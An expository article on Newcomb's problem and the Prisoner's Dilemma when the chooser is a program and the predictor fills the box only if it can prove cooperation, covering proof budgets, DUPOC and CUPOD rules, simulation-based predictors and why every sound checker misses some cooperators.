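# Newcomb problems in which the predictor rewards only programs it can prove will cooperate

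## Newcomb's problem with a program as the chooser

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory about how an agent should choose when somebody else has already predicted its choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Later writers replaced the chooser with a computer program. The predictor can then read the program's source code and, in some versions, pays out only if it can prove what the program will do.

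Neal (2026) restates the usual version in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A participant faces two boxes, an open one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The participant may take only the opaque box ("one-box") or both ("two-box"). Beforehand, a predictor examined the participant and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nobody can change the contents afterwards. The participant knows all this and has good reason to think the predictor is usually right.

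The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so probably end up with more money. The predictor probably foresaw their choice and put $1 million in the box, whereas someone who takes both boxes probably finds the opaque one empty and gets only $1,000.

The case for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed. Taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. Game theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it does better whatever the other party has done.

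Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. He thinks taking both boxes is right for any predictor that could exist today. He makes an exception for a predictor that accurately simulates the participant's thoughts, because the participant could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Each argument belongs to a general theory of choice. Both theories tell an agent to pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes A for the act and U for the resulting utility, and defines the two theories as follows:

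- Evidential decision theory picks the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among the cases in which agents in fact do a.
- Causal decision theory picks the act a that maximises E(U(a)), where U(a) is the utility that would follow if an outside intervention set the act to a and left alone everything that the act does not cause.

Causal decision theory takes the dependence of outcomes on options to be "causal rather than merely evidential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it. In a stock example, a gene makes people likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers then get cancer more often than others, which lowers the value that evidential decision theory assigns to smoking. The value that causal decision theory assigns is unaffected, because making someone smoke would not give them cancer.

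In Newcomb's problem the calculation is short. Let q be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for either choice, and let utility be proportional to money. For the evidential theory, one-boxing is worth

q × 1,000,000

and two-boxing is worth

q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q.

The first sum exceeds the second when 2,000,000q > 1,001,000, that is, when q > 0.5005. The causal theory instead uses the probability m that the million is already in the box, which the choice does not affect. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000m and two-boxing 1,000,000m + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of m, regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

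The threshold comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) gives it as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. Here r is 0.001, so the two theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, rather than nearly infallible as in the usual story. With $500,000 in the open box, the threshold would be 0.75. Lewis also considers a predictor that is better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other, in which case the average of the two accuracies has to pass the threshold.

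### A program in place of the chooser

Lewis thought that the best way to predict a choice was to make a replica of the chooser, put it in a replica of the situation and watch what it does. He allowed the replica to take various forms, including a pattern of bits in a computer. Nobody can build a good replica of a human chooser, and Neal calls prediction by thought simulation "currently fantastic". But if the chooser is a deterministic program, a copy of its code is an exact replica.

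Replacing people with programs changes little by itself. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) is a podcast interview about games in which each player submits a program to play on their behalf. In it, Oesterheld points out that it hardly matters whether a player cooperates directly or submits a program that loops ten times and then cooperates. The crucial addition is that each program receives the other's source code as input, so its behavior can depend on that code.

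For Newcomb's problem the programmer Vladimir Slepnev compressed the whole set-up into a few lines. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes a world program U that contains the agent A as a part. (UDT is "updateless decision theory", the approach he was trying to make precise.) Lightly rewritten, with the boxes renamed, the program is:

```
def U():
    open_box = 1000
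    opaque_box = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque_box
    return open_box + opaque_box
```

A() runs the agent and returns its answer, which is 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. In the line that begins with `opaque_box`, the world program predicts the choice by running the agent, and fills the box if the answer is 1. It then runs the agent again for the actual choice and pays out. U() returns the agent's utility. Since A takes no input and does not randomise, the two runs always agree, so U() can only be 1,000,000 or 1,000.

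The predictor here is never wrong, and the code does the same calculation twice rather than making a forecast in the ordinary sense. Lewis would have accepted this, since he held that the prediction could come before, during or after the choice, provided that the choice had no causal effect on it.

The agent has access to the source code of both A and U. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010), which sets out an earlier version of the model with functions called `world()` and `agent()`, states that there is therefore no uncertainty about the facts. But having a program's text is different from knowing its output, and the agent cannot find its own output by running itself, because the copy would run a further copy, and so on without end. The text of U also doesn't label which part is the agent and which part is the rest of the world, so the agent has to find the copies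 of itself in the code, as Slepnev explains in the discussion under the 2011 post. If someone replaced U with a scrambled program that the agent could prove equivalent, the agent could do just as well.

Speaking of choice in such a world is odd because U takes no inputs, so its output is as fixed as the product of seven and eight. *Controlling constant programs* (Nesov, 2010) takes up this point. In an ordinary control problem, the outcome depends on a variable that can be adjusted. Here there is no variable, and the agent "controls" a constant in the sense that the agent's own code is part of what determines it.

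### Proofs about programs

One can prove things about a program as well as run it. A formal proof is a list of statements in a symbolic language. Each statement either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the last one is the theorem. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a computer can do it.

To prove that if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000, suppose that A() = 1. By the third line of the program, the opaque box then holds 1,000,000, and by the test that follows, U returns the content of that box. In the same way, if A() = 2, the opaque box holds 0 and U() = 1,000. Slepnev remarks that neither proof requires looking inside A. Proving that A() = 1 does require it. The most straightforward proof is a complete step-by-step record of the agent's run until it returns 1. A shorter proof may use the structure of the code, such as the fact that every branch quickly ends by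 returning 1.

A *proof system* is a fixed set of axioms and rules. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. PA can express claims about programs because logicians can code texts, the steps of a computation and proofs as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes a PA formula stating that the number p codes a correct proof of the statement with number x. "Statement x is provable" then means that such a p exists, so PA can also express claims about its own proofs.

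Logicians write "it is provable that" as □, and *A primer on provability logic* translates this notation back into arithmetic for use with agents that know each other's source code. The position of the negation sign (¬, "not") changes a formula's meaning. □(A() = 1) means that the system proves the agent one-boxes, and □¬(A() = 1) means that the system proves it does not. ¬□(A() = 1) means only that the system has no proof that the agent one-boxes, which leaves open what the agent does.

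A proof system is *sound* if it proves only true statements about what programs do. If the system is sound, X follows from □X. The reverse inference, from X to □X, can fail because a system such as PA leaves some true statements unproved, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if X is provable, then X" only for those X that it proves, so it cannot prove its own soundness in general.

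Soundness, which means proving nothing false, is a stronger condition than consistency, which means proving no contradictions. Slepnev's 2011 agent starts with the rule that if the proof system proves the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action at once. Any such proof would therefore have a false conclusion. Slepnev first wrote that this would make the system inconsistent, then changed the word to "unsound" after a reader's correction. A system can prove something false without ever proving the opposite. The argument that his agent one-boxes requires the system to be sound.

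The remaining notion is the *proof budget*, the maximum length of proof, written k, that a searcher will consider. Slepnev's 2010 agent searches machine-checkable proofs up to a set length for theorems of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", then takes the action with the largest u it has found. Some limit is necessary in practice, because a search for a proof that does not exist would otherwise never stop. But □X means that a proof of some finite length exists, so failing to find one of length k or less does not establish ¬□X. Slepnev came to dislike the limit as "a magic constant" that nothing in the world program determines. His 2011 model removes it by using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop, and therefore whether a proof of any length exists.

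### The match with the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each either cooperate or defect. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, so defecting dominates cooperating for each player, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

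Now put the predictor in the second player's seat and count filling the opaque box as its way of cooperating. The agent's payoffs are these:

| | Predictor fills the opaque box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | R = $1,000,000 | S = $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | T = $1,001,000 | P = $1,000 |

The payoffs are in the required order, which is why writers on the subject call one-boxing *cooperating* and two-boxing *defecting*. In Slepnev's program only R and P can occur. For T, the predictor would have to fill the box for an agent that then takes both boxes, and for S, it would have to leave the box empty for an agent that one-boxes.

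The table shows only the chooser's payoffs, because Newcomb's predictor has no money at stake. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, calls the Prisoner's Dilemma a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem. Lewis gives both sides payoffs by offering each of two prisoners $1,000 and giving each a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. Each prisoner then faces a Newcomb problem in which the other serves as a rough replica. The replica can be very rough, because the accuracy threshold is only 0.5005. Lewis, a convinced two-boxer, concluded that one should defect in both problems however alike the two parties are.

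Neal doubts the analogy and thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to an "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem, which he introduces to make the case for two-boxing clearer. His doubt has some force for human prisoners, since it is hard to say how well one person's choice predicts another's. It has less force where one program can read the other's code, because the prediction no longer has to rely on the two being alike.

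### Two other rules for filling the box

Slepnev's world program fills the opaque box if the agent one-boxes, however it reaches that choice. Under two other rules, how the agent chooses matters. Under the first, the predictor searches for a proof that A() = 1, in a fixed proof system and within a budget k, and fills the box only if it finds one. In the code, a proof search replaces the test `A() == 1` in the line for the opaque box, while the line for the actual choice does not change. Under the second, the predictor leaves the box empty for any program that chooses at random, a condition Nozick attached to the human version in 1969.

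## How a demand for proof changes the payoffs

When the predictor demands a proof, Slepnev's world program becomes:

```
def U():
    open_box = 1000
    opaque_box = 1000000 if proof_search(k, "A() == 1") else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque_box
    return open_box + opaque_box
```

`proof_search(k, s)` returns True if the proof system can prove the statement s in at most k symbols, and False otherwise. In logical notation, the predictor fills the box if and only if □ₖ(A() = 1), where □ₖ means "provable in at most k symbols". The program still runs the agent to get its actual choice, so the prediction and the choice can now differ.

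The same test appears in work on the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) defines FairBot as a program that cooperates if the proof system proves that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version with a limit on proof length, called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". A predictor that demands proof is DUPOC as the second player, where filling the box counts as cooperating.

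Under this rule, which can be called the proof rule, an agent's payoff depends on what it does and on whether the predictor can prove it:

| Agent | Proof of one-boxing found? | Opaque box | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable cooperator | Yes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Unproved cooperator | No | Empty | $0 |
| Defector | No | Empty | $1,000 |

The table has no row for an agent that takes both boxes and finds the million, because the proof system is sound. If the opaque box is full, the predictor has found a proof that A() = 1, so the agent does one-box. Critch and colleagues prove the corresponding result for DUPOC, that for any k, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since verified this result in the proof assistant Lean.

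If the agent halts, the proof system only needs to be consistent to keep the predictor from filling the box for a two-boxer. When the agent two-boxes, a complete record of its run is a proof that A() = 2, so a system that also proved A() = 1 would contradict itself. In an inconsistent system, every statement has a proof, so a predictor with a large enough budget would fill the box for every agent.

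An observer can infer less from an empty box than from a full one, because the predictor leaves the box empty both for two-boxers and for one-boxers whose choice it failed to prove. As Duclaux and colleagues stress, failing to find a proof that a program will one-box does not prove that it will two-box.

### Comparison with a perfect predictor

The $0 row is the main difference from a predictor that is always right. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) considers two ways of dividing up the possibilities in the ordinary problem: by which choice the predictor forecast, and by whether the forecast was correct. On the second division, neither choice dominates the other, because one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is correct and $0 if it is mistaken, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is correct and $1,001,000 if it is mistaken.

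A perfect predictor eliminates both payoffs that come from wrong predictions, so one-boxers always get the million and two-boxers always get $1,000, as in Slepnev's original program. A predictor that requires proof eliminates only the payoff for a two-boxer mistaken for a one-boxer. It still treats some one-boxers as two-boxers because the proofs that they will one-box are too long for its search limit, and those agents get nothing.

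An agent that the predictor cannot verify does better by defecting. The box that could hold the million is empty whatever the agent chooses, so one-boxing brings $0 and two-boxing brings $1,000. Causal and evidential decision theory agree here. If the agent knows that the predictor cannot find a proof within its budget, one-boxing is not evidence that the million is there.

### How likely verification has to be

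A programmer often won't know whether the predictor will find a proof. Let q be the probability that it verifies a cooperating program. The program is deterministic and the search is mechanical, so q measures the programmer's uncertainty, for example about the size of k or the length of the shortest proof. Using the letters of the Prisoner's Dilemma (T for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for sucker), a cooperating program is worth

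qR + (1 − q)S

and a defecting program is worth P for certain. Cooperating is better when

q > (P − S) / (R − S).

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better when q, the probability that the predictor will verify a one-boxing program, is greater than 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.001. A programmer who thinks this probability is one in five hundred should therefore write a one-boxer, which is worth $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for a two-boxer. Causal decision theory also allows this calculation if the programmer chooses the program before the predictor reads the code, because the choice then causes the box to be full or empty.

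The threshold agrees with Lewis's result for a predictor that predicts one kind of chooser more accurately than the other. Here the predictor is right about every two-boxer and about a share q of one-boxers, so its average accuracy is (1 + q)/2. This exceeds Lewis's threshold of 0.5005 exactly when q exceeds 0.001.

The threshold is low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with the traditional payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in its experiments. With those payoffs, cooperating is better only if q > 1/3. If the chance of verification is one in four, a cooperating program gets 0.75 on average, while a defector gets 1.

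T does not appear in the formula, because no agent can get the temptation payoff from a sound verifier. It does matter when the other party can be fooled. If the predictor is right with probability q about both kinds of agent, cooperating is better when

q > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)),

which gives the familiar 0.5005 for Newcomb's problem and 5/7, or about 0.71, for the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Demanding proof therefore lowers the accuracy that the predictor needs on cooperators, since defectors have no chance of a windfall.

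Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior by reading its code, without proofs. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and ran the programs to get the right answers. The best model they tested, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the programs after the researchers had removed comments and class names, and about 84% after they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Both figures are above the 5/7 threshold, but that threshold assumes that mistakes about cooperators and mistakes about defectors are equally likely, and the figures combine the two. Whoever wrote these programs also had no reason to mislead a reader. Someone who submits a defector in the hope of collecting T from a judge that only reads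 the code does have a reason to disguise it, but no disguise will get a defector past a sound proof search.

### What provability is worth

Suppose now that a programmer can pay to make a program provable, for instance by rewriting it in a simpler form. If the predictor is sure to verify the new version, the change is worth:

- R − P = $999,000 to a defector, which gives up the $1,000 in the open box and gets the million;
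- R − S = $1,000,000 to an unproved cooperator, which already one-boxes and only has to make this evident.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the corresponding gains are 2 and 3 points.

These are upper limits, since a rewritten program may still fail the search. If the change raises a cooperator's chance of verification from q₀ to q₁, it is worth (q₁ − q₀)(R − S). An increase from 0.2 to 0.7 would be worth $500,000. A defector rewritten as a cooperator with chance q₁ of verification gains 1,000,000q₁ − 1,000 dollars, which is negative if q₁ is below 0.001.

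An unproved cooperator can thus gain $1,000,000 by becoming provable or $1,000 by starting to two-box. Becoming provable is far more attractive, but if the program can't do that, two-boxing is its only way to improve its payoff.

The predictor rewards only cooperation that a limited proof search can verify, which Critch and colleagues call *legible* cooperation. They remark that DUPOC gives no reward to an opponent made of "spaghetti code", however cooperative it is. If two programs return the same answer, one can receive $1,000,000 and the other $0 because the first is easier to analyse. Whether that makes the test unfair is disputed.

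Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the verifier in the Prisoner's Dilemma also has a stake in the outcome. A DUPOC player that fails to verify a cooperator defects against it and collects 5 points instead of 3, so it has no immediate reason to search longer for proofs about cooperators it has missed. But if the programmers of those cooperators notice that their programs are scoring 0 and replace them with defectors, the DUPOC player's payoff falls to 1.

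### Reversing the burden of proof

The predictor could instead trust the agent unless it finds evidence to the contrary. The line for the opaque box then reads:

```
    opaque_box = 0 if proof_search(k, "A() == 2") else 1000000
```

This predictor follows CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). The table compares CUPOD with the proof rule. "Proof" here means a proof, within the budget, of what the agent actually does.

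| Agent | Fill only if there is a proof of one-boxing | Fill unless there is a proof of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, proof exists | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxes, no proof | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxes, proof exists | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxes, no proof | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Because the predictor's proofs are sound, it cannot prove that a one-boxer two-boxes, so every one-boxer now finds the million, however complicated its code. In Critch and colleagues' terms, CUPOD never exploits its opponent. The $0 outcome is no longer possible, but a two-boxer that the predictor fails to detect can again get $1,001,000.

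Let d be the probability that the predictor detects a defector. Defecting is worth dP + (1 − d)T and cooperating is worth R, so defecting is better when

d < (T − R) / (T − P).

With Newcomb's sums, this ratio is 1,000 / 1,000,000, so two-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of detection is below 0.001. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting has the higher expected payoff whenever that chance is below 1/2. The reversed rule works fairly well in Newcomb's problem, where a program that two-boxes risks 1,000,000 to gain 1,000, but much less well in games where the gain from defecting is larger relative to the possible loss.

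With a small proof budget, a program can fail to detect defection that is obvious to a human reader. Critch and colleagues consider CUPOD with a budget of ten characters against DefectBot, which ignores its input and always defects. No proof that DefectBot will defect fits into ten characters, so CUPOD cooperates and DefectBot exploits it. With a budget of a billion characters, which they estimate at around 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

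The proof rule can also fail by defecting against a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show, for their proof system, that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in two programs, including in the statements they try to prove, also swaps the actions in the outcome. The swap turns CUPOD into DUPOC and DefectBot into a program that always cooperates. Since CUPOD with a ten-character budget cooperates with DefectBot, DUPOC with the same budget defects against the unconditional cooperator. In Newcomb's problem, a program whose only instruction is to one-box would get $0 from a predictor with that budget. If the predictor instead filled the opaque box unless it could prove two-boxing, a program whose only instruction is to two-box would get $1,001,000. The symmetry applies only to which proof searches succeed, because the programs contain no payoffs.

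Under the reversed rule, a program can gain by being hard to analyse. A defector whose code the predictor can analyse gains $1,000,000 by making that code too obscure. A cooperator gains $1,000 by becoming an undetected defector, and nothing by making its code clearer. Under the proof rule, obscurity never helps. A defector gets $1,000 whether or not the predictor understands its code, and a cooperator can lose the $1,000,000 by becoming too obscure.

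Duclaux and colleagues have a general result about this kind of evasion. In their terms, a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always swap its program for one that takes any action it likes and that the opponent cannot tell from the original. If both players can do this, the equilibria between non-randomised programs have exactly the same outcomes as the pure-action equilibria of the original game, so reading programs does not change what is stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. In their example, a player observes the other's program only on a set of test inputs, so the program can behave differently on all other inputs without being detected.

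In their model, players are limited in what they can see, whereas Newcomb's predictor sees the whole code but runs out of budget. The effect on the reversed rule is similar, because a sufficiently obscure defector can replace a cooperator without changing the predictor's response. Under the proof rule, this substitution fails because there is no proof that the new program one-boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

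### Searching for both proofs

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a third design, in which the predictor goes through the proofs of a formal system and stops at the first one that settles the agent's choice. It fills the box if the proof shows that the agent one-boxes and empties it if the proof shows that the agent two-boxes.

If proofs have a length limit, the predictor may find neither a proof that the agent will cooperate nor a proof that it won't, so the designer has to specify what the predictor does in that case. In the post, it empties the box. Without a limit, there would always be a proof one way or the other for an agent that halts, since the record of its run is such a proof.

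The choice of default determines most of the payoffs. A sound system cannot prove both that an agent one-boxes and that it two-boxes. If the default is an empty box, the predictor fills the box exactly when it finds a proof of one-boxing, because the box stays empty whether it finds a proof of two-boxing or no proof at all. If the default is a full box, the predictor fills it unless it finds a proof of two-boxing. So for any agent whose choice does not depend on how the predictor works, the two-sided search gives the same payoffs as one of the two columns above, and the default determines which.

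The gap came up on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* by cousin_it (2014), a pseudonym of Slepnev. A commenter called lackofcheese was trying to draw a decision tree for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction, and thought the problem left two things unspecified. These were which proof the predictor would find first if proofs of one-boxing and of two-boxing were both valid, and what it would do if it found no proof. In the same comment, lackofcheese proposed dropping the search for a proof of two-boxing and having the predictor fill the box if and only if it finds a proof of one-boxing within its limit, as FairBot would. This is the proof rule, and it removes the ambiguity in the predictor.

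cousin_it replied that both proofs could not be valid, because the predictor's proof system is sound. He accepted the second point, calling it "the underspecified part", and guessed that the predictor should leave the opaque box empty. But he expected that the proof-searching agent under discussion would still two-box if the predictor followed the proposed rule.

lackofcheese did not fully concede the first question. Some agents do whatever the predictor predicts, whether that is one-boxing or two-boxing. Only one of the two proofs, that such an agent one-boxes or that it two-boxes, can be valid. The agent's description does not specify which, and lackofcheese thought the answer would depend on the details of the predictor's search.

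The payoff to an agent that does the opposite of what the predictor expects can depend heavily on the default. lackofcheese's tree left this case open by writing y for the probability that the predictor expects such an agent to one-box. If the predictor fills the opaque box, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Otherwise it takes only the empty box and gets $0. Its average payoff is 1,001,000y dollars, which exceeds the $1,000,000 from straightforward one-boxing only if y is above 1,000/1,001.

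With a two-sided proof search, the contrary agent can work out y before choosing, because the search has a length limit and so always ends, and the agent can run it too. If the predictor proves that the agent one-boxes, it fills the box and the agent takes both, so the predictor has proved something false. If it proves that the agent two-boxes, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes only that box, so the proved statement is again false. A sound system can't prove false statements, so both searches fail, whatever the length limit. If the default is an empty box, then y = 0 and the agent gets $0. If the default is a full box, then y = 1 and it gets $1,001,000.

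## How the predictor checks a program, and which cooperators it misses

Under the proof rule, a one-boxer gets nothing if the predictor fails to verify it, so its reward depends on how the predictor checks the code. The predictor could search for a proof, compare the code with an approved text, run it to see what it returns, or ask the programmer to supply a proof.

### Comparing the code with an approved text

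In the simplest check, the predictor compares the agent's source code with the text of a program already known to one-box, and fills the box if the two are identical. The comparison takes a single pass through the code.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can use its own code as the approved text. In the 1980s R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, and no defector can exploit it, because a program with the same code does the same thing.

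CliqueBot is weak because it checks a program's text and ignores its behavior. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that CliqueBot would defect against a copy of itself with one comment changed, even though comments don't affect what a program does. A CliqueBot written in C++ and one written in Python would also defect against each other. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that checked programs this way would leave the opaque box empty for a one-boxer whose code had an extra comment.

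The predictor could instead hold a list of approved programs. Barasz and colleagues consider this repair for CliqueBot and find it brittle, because somebody has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list. The predictor does no reasoning, so its accuracy depends on the judgement of the people who compiled the list.

### Running the program

A predictor can also run the agent's code for up to N steps and fill the box if the agent returns 1 in that time. Comments and formatting no longer matter. If the agent is deterministic, a completed run shows what it will return. Because the record of a run is also a proof, Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability "two sides of the same coin". In their model, every run has a limited supply of "fuel", and adding more can produce an answer where there was none before but never changes an existing answer.

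This method misses slow cooperators, because the predictor cannot distinguish an agent that would one-box at step N + 1 from one that never stops.

The predictor also has trouble predicting an agent that simulates it. Suppose the agent runs the predictor's code to find out whether the box is full, then one-boxes if it is and two-boxes if it is not. To predict the agent, the predictor has to run it, which means running the predictor again, and so on without end. A limit of N steps stops this regress, but the predictor's run of the agent contains another run of the predictor with its own allowance of N steps, so it cannot finish within the limit. The box stays empty, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,000.

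Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a remedy that he first proposed in 2019. His program, the "ε-grounded Fair Bot", cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its action. As a predictor in Newcomb's problem, it would look like this:

```
def predictor():
    if random() < epsilon:
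        return "fill"
    return "fill" if A() == 1 else "empty"
```

There is no step limit. With the agent just described, each run of the predictor has probability ε of ending the regress, so the regress ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε runs (100 if ε = 0.01). The innermost run always ends in "fill", and each program further out copies that cooperative answer. The box is therefore full and the agent one-boxes, however small ε is.

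The disadvantage is that the predictor sometimes fills the box for a two-boxer. A program that always two-boxes gets 1,000 + 1,000,000ε dollars on average, or $11,000 with ε = 0.01. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Oesterheld uses, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a defector gets 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε points on average. This is no better than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 2/3, the limit he gives. With the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, the limit is 0.999.

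Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports that supporters of simulation find it more robust than proof search and easier to think about. But without a step limit, a predictor that has to simulate the agent to the end takes at least as long as the agent does, and it may never finish if the agent runs forever.

### Searching for a proof

The simplest proof search checks every string of up to k symbols to see whether it is a proof that A() = 1. This can succeed where running the agent fails, because a proof can use general facts about the code without having to follow each step of the run.

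Critch measures the length of a proof in characters rather than lines, because a single line can be too long for any computer to store. The length also depends on the notation. Traditional PA writes the number 5 as SSSSS0, where S means "the successor of", so writing a billion takes more than a billion symbols. Critch's system uses binary, in which a billion takes 30 digits, and it allows abbreviations.

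The time an exhaustive search takes grows exponentially with k. If the system has 50 symbols, there are 50ᵏ strings of length k, so every additional symbol makes the search about 50 times longer. A machine that had tested a billion billion strings per second since the Big Bang would still not have tested every string of length 21. A search that builds only valid proofs would test fewer strings, but the number of possible proofs still multiplies with each step. Duclaux and colleagues note that their programs' searches are finite but computationally impractical, so the researchers prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

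A practical predictor would have to search for proofs selectively. It would remain sound as long as it checked every proof it found, but it would overlook some proofs within its budget and so miss more cooperators than an exhaustive search would.

### Checking a proof that the agent supplies

Because checking a proof is so much cheaper than finding one, the predictor can leave the search to the agent's programmer. The programmer submits a proof along with the code, and the line for the opaque box becomes:

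```
    opaque_box = 1000000 if check(proof, "A() == 1") else 0
```

The time the predictor needs now grows with the length of the submitted proof, instead of with the number of possible proofs. An ordinary computer can quickly check a proof a million symbols long, but an exhaustive search would never reach one that long.

The computer scientist George Necula introduced this arrangement for software safety in the 1990s under the name *proof-carrying code*. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the code obeys certain rules, for example that it never reads memory it isn't allowed to read. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the code. The recipient has to trust the checker but not the supplier, because a false claim has no valid proof.

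The drawback for Newcomb's predictor is that the agent's side must supply the proof that the program will cooperate. If a program comes without one, the predictor leaves the box empty, even if a short proof exists and nobody has looked for it.

### Why every sound checker misses some cooperators

No checker that always gives an answer can be right about every program. Suppose there were one, V, which answers "yes" if a program one-boxes and "no" if it does not. A programmer could then write this agent:

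```
def A():
    if V(source_of_A) == "yes":
        return 2
    return 1
```

The agent can use its own source code because a program can reproduce its own text, which programmers call *quining*. It two-boxes if V answers "yes" and one-boxes if V answers "no", so V is wrong either way.

The argument resembles Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell for every program whether it will ever stop. A perfect checker for one-boxing would also solve the halting problem. For any program M, one can write an agent that runs M, discards the result and then one-boxes. This agent one-boxes if and only if M stops.

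*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute, unless all programs or no programs have it. No program can decide such a property correctly in every case. The theorem applies to whether a program one-boxes, but not to whether its code contains a comment, which depends only on the text.

If V is sound, it must output "no" for the contrary agent, which then one-boxes and gets an empty box. So every sound checker that always halts misses at least one cooperator. Requiring agents to halt would not help, because the contrary agent halts whenever V does.

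When V is a proof search with a budget of k symbols, a record of the agent's run proves that it one-boxes, but the record is longer than k symbols. A predictor with a large enough budget would therefore verify this agent, but a programmer could write another agent that does the opposite of what the larger search predicts.

If the predictor accepted only agents that finish within N steps, it could run each one to the end and always be right. An agent that contains the predictor's own check would be too slow to qualify. Alternatively, the predictor could search for proofs without a length limit. It could then verify every one-boxer that halts, but it would not always give an answer. Oesterheld notes that DUPOC without a limit is not a computer program in the usual sense, because provability is undecidable.

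### Three programs that always one-box

The simplest cooperator has one instruction:

```
def A():
    return 1
```

The predictor verifies it by running it or by finding a proof a few lines long, unless the budget is as small as the ten characters in the earlier example.

The next program counts down from a trillion before it one-boxes:

```
def A():
    n = 10**12
    while n > 0:
        n = n - 1
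    return 1
```

The countdown has no effect on the choice, but a predictor that runs the agent for fewer than a trillion steps leaves the box empty. The obvious proof, which records every step, is far too long for any realistic budget. A much shorter proof uses induction. The loop stops if n starts at 0. If it stops from some starting value, it also stops from the next one up, because one pass brings n back to the earlier value. So it stops from every starting value, including a trillion, and the agent then returns 1.

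Some delays have no such shortcut. Suppose an agent repeatedly scrambles a number until the result ends in nine zeros, and then one-boxes. If the scrambling has no exploitable pattern, the shortest proof anyone can find that the agent one-boxes may be a record of the whole run.

Whether the short proof is available also depends on the axioms. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) uses a very weak theory called R₀, which contains facts about the sums and products of particular numbers but has no induction. A theorem in the paper implies that if a program halts and one-boxes, even R₀ can prove that it does, given no limit on proof length. Moving to PA therefore adds no new provable cooperators among these programs, but it makes some proofs short enough to fit the budget.

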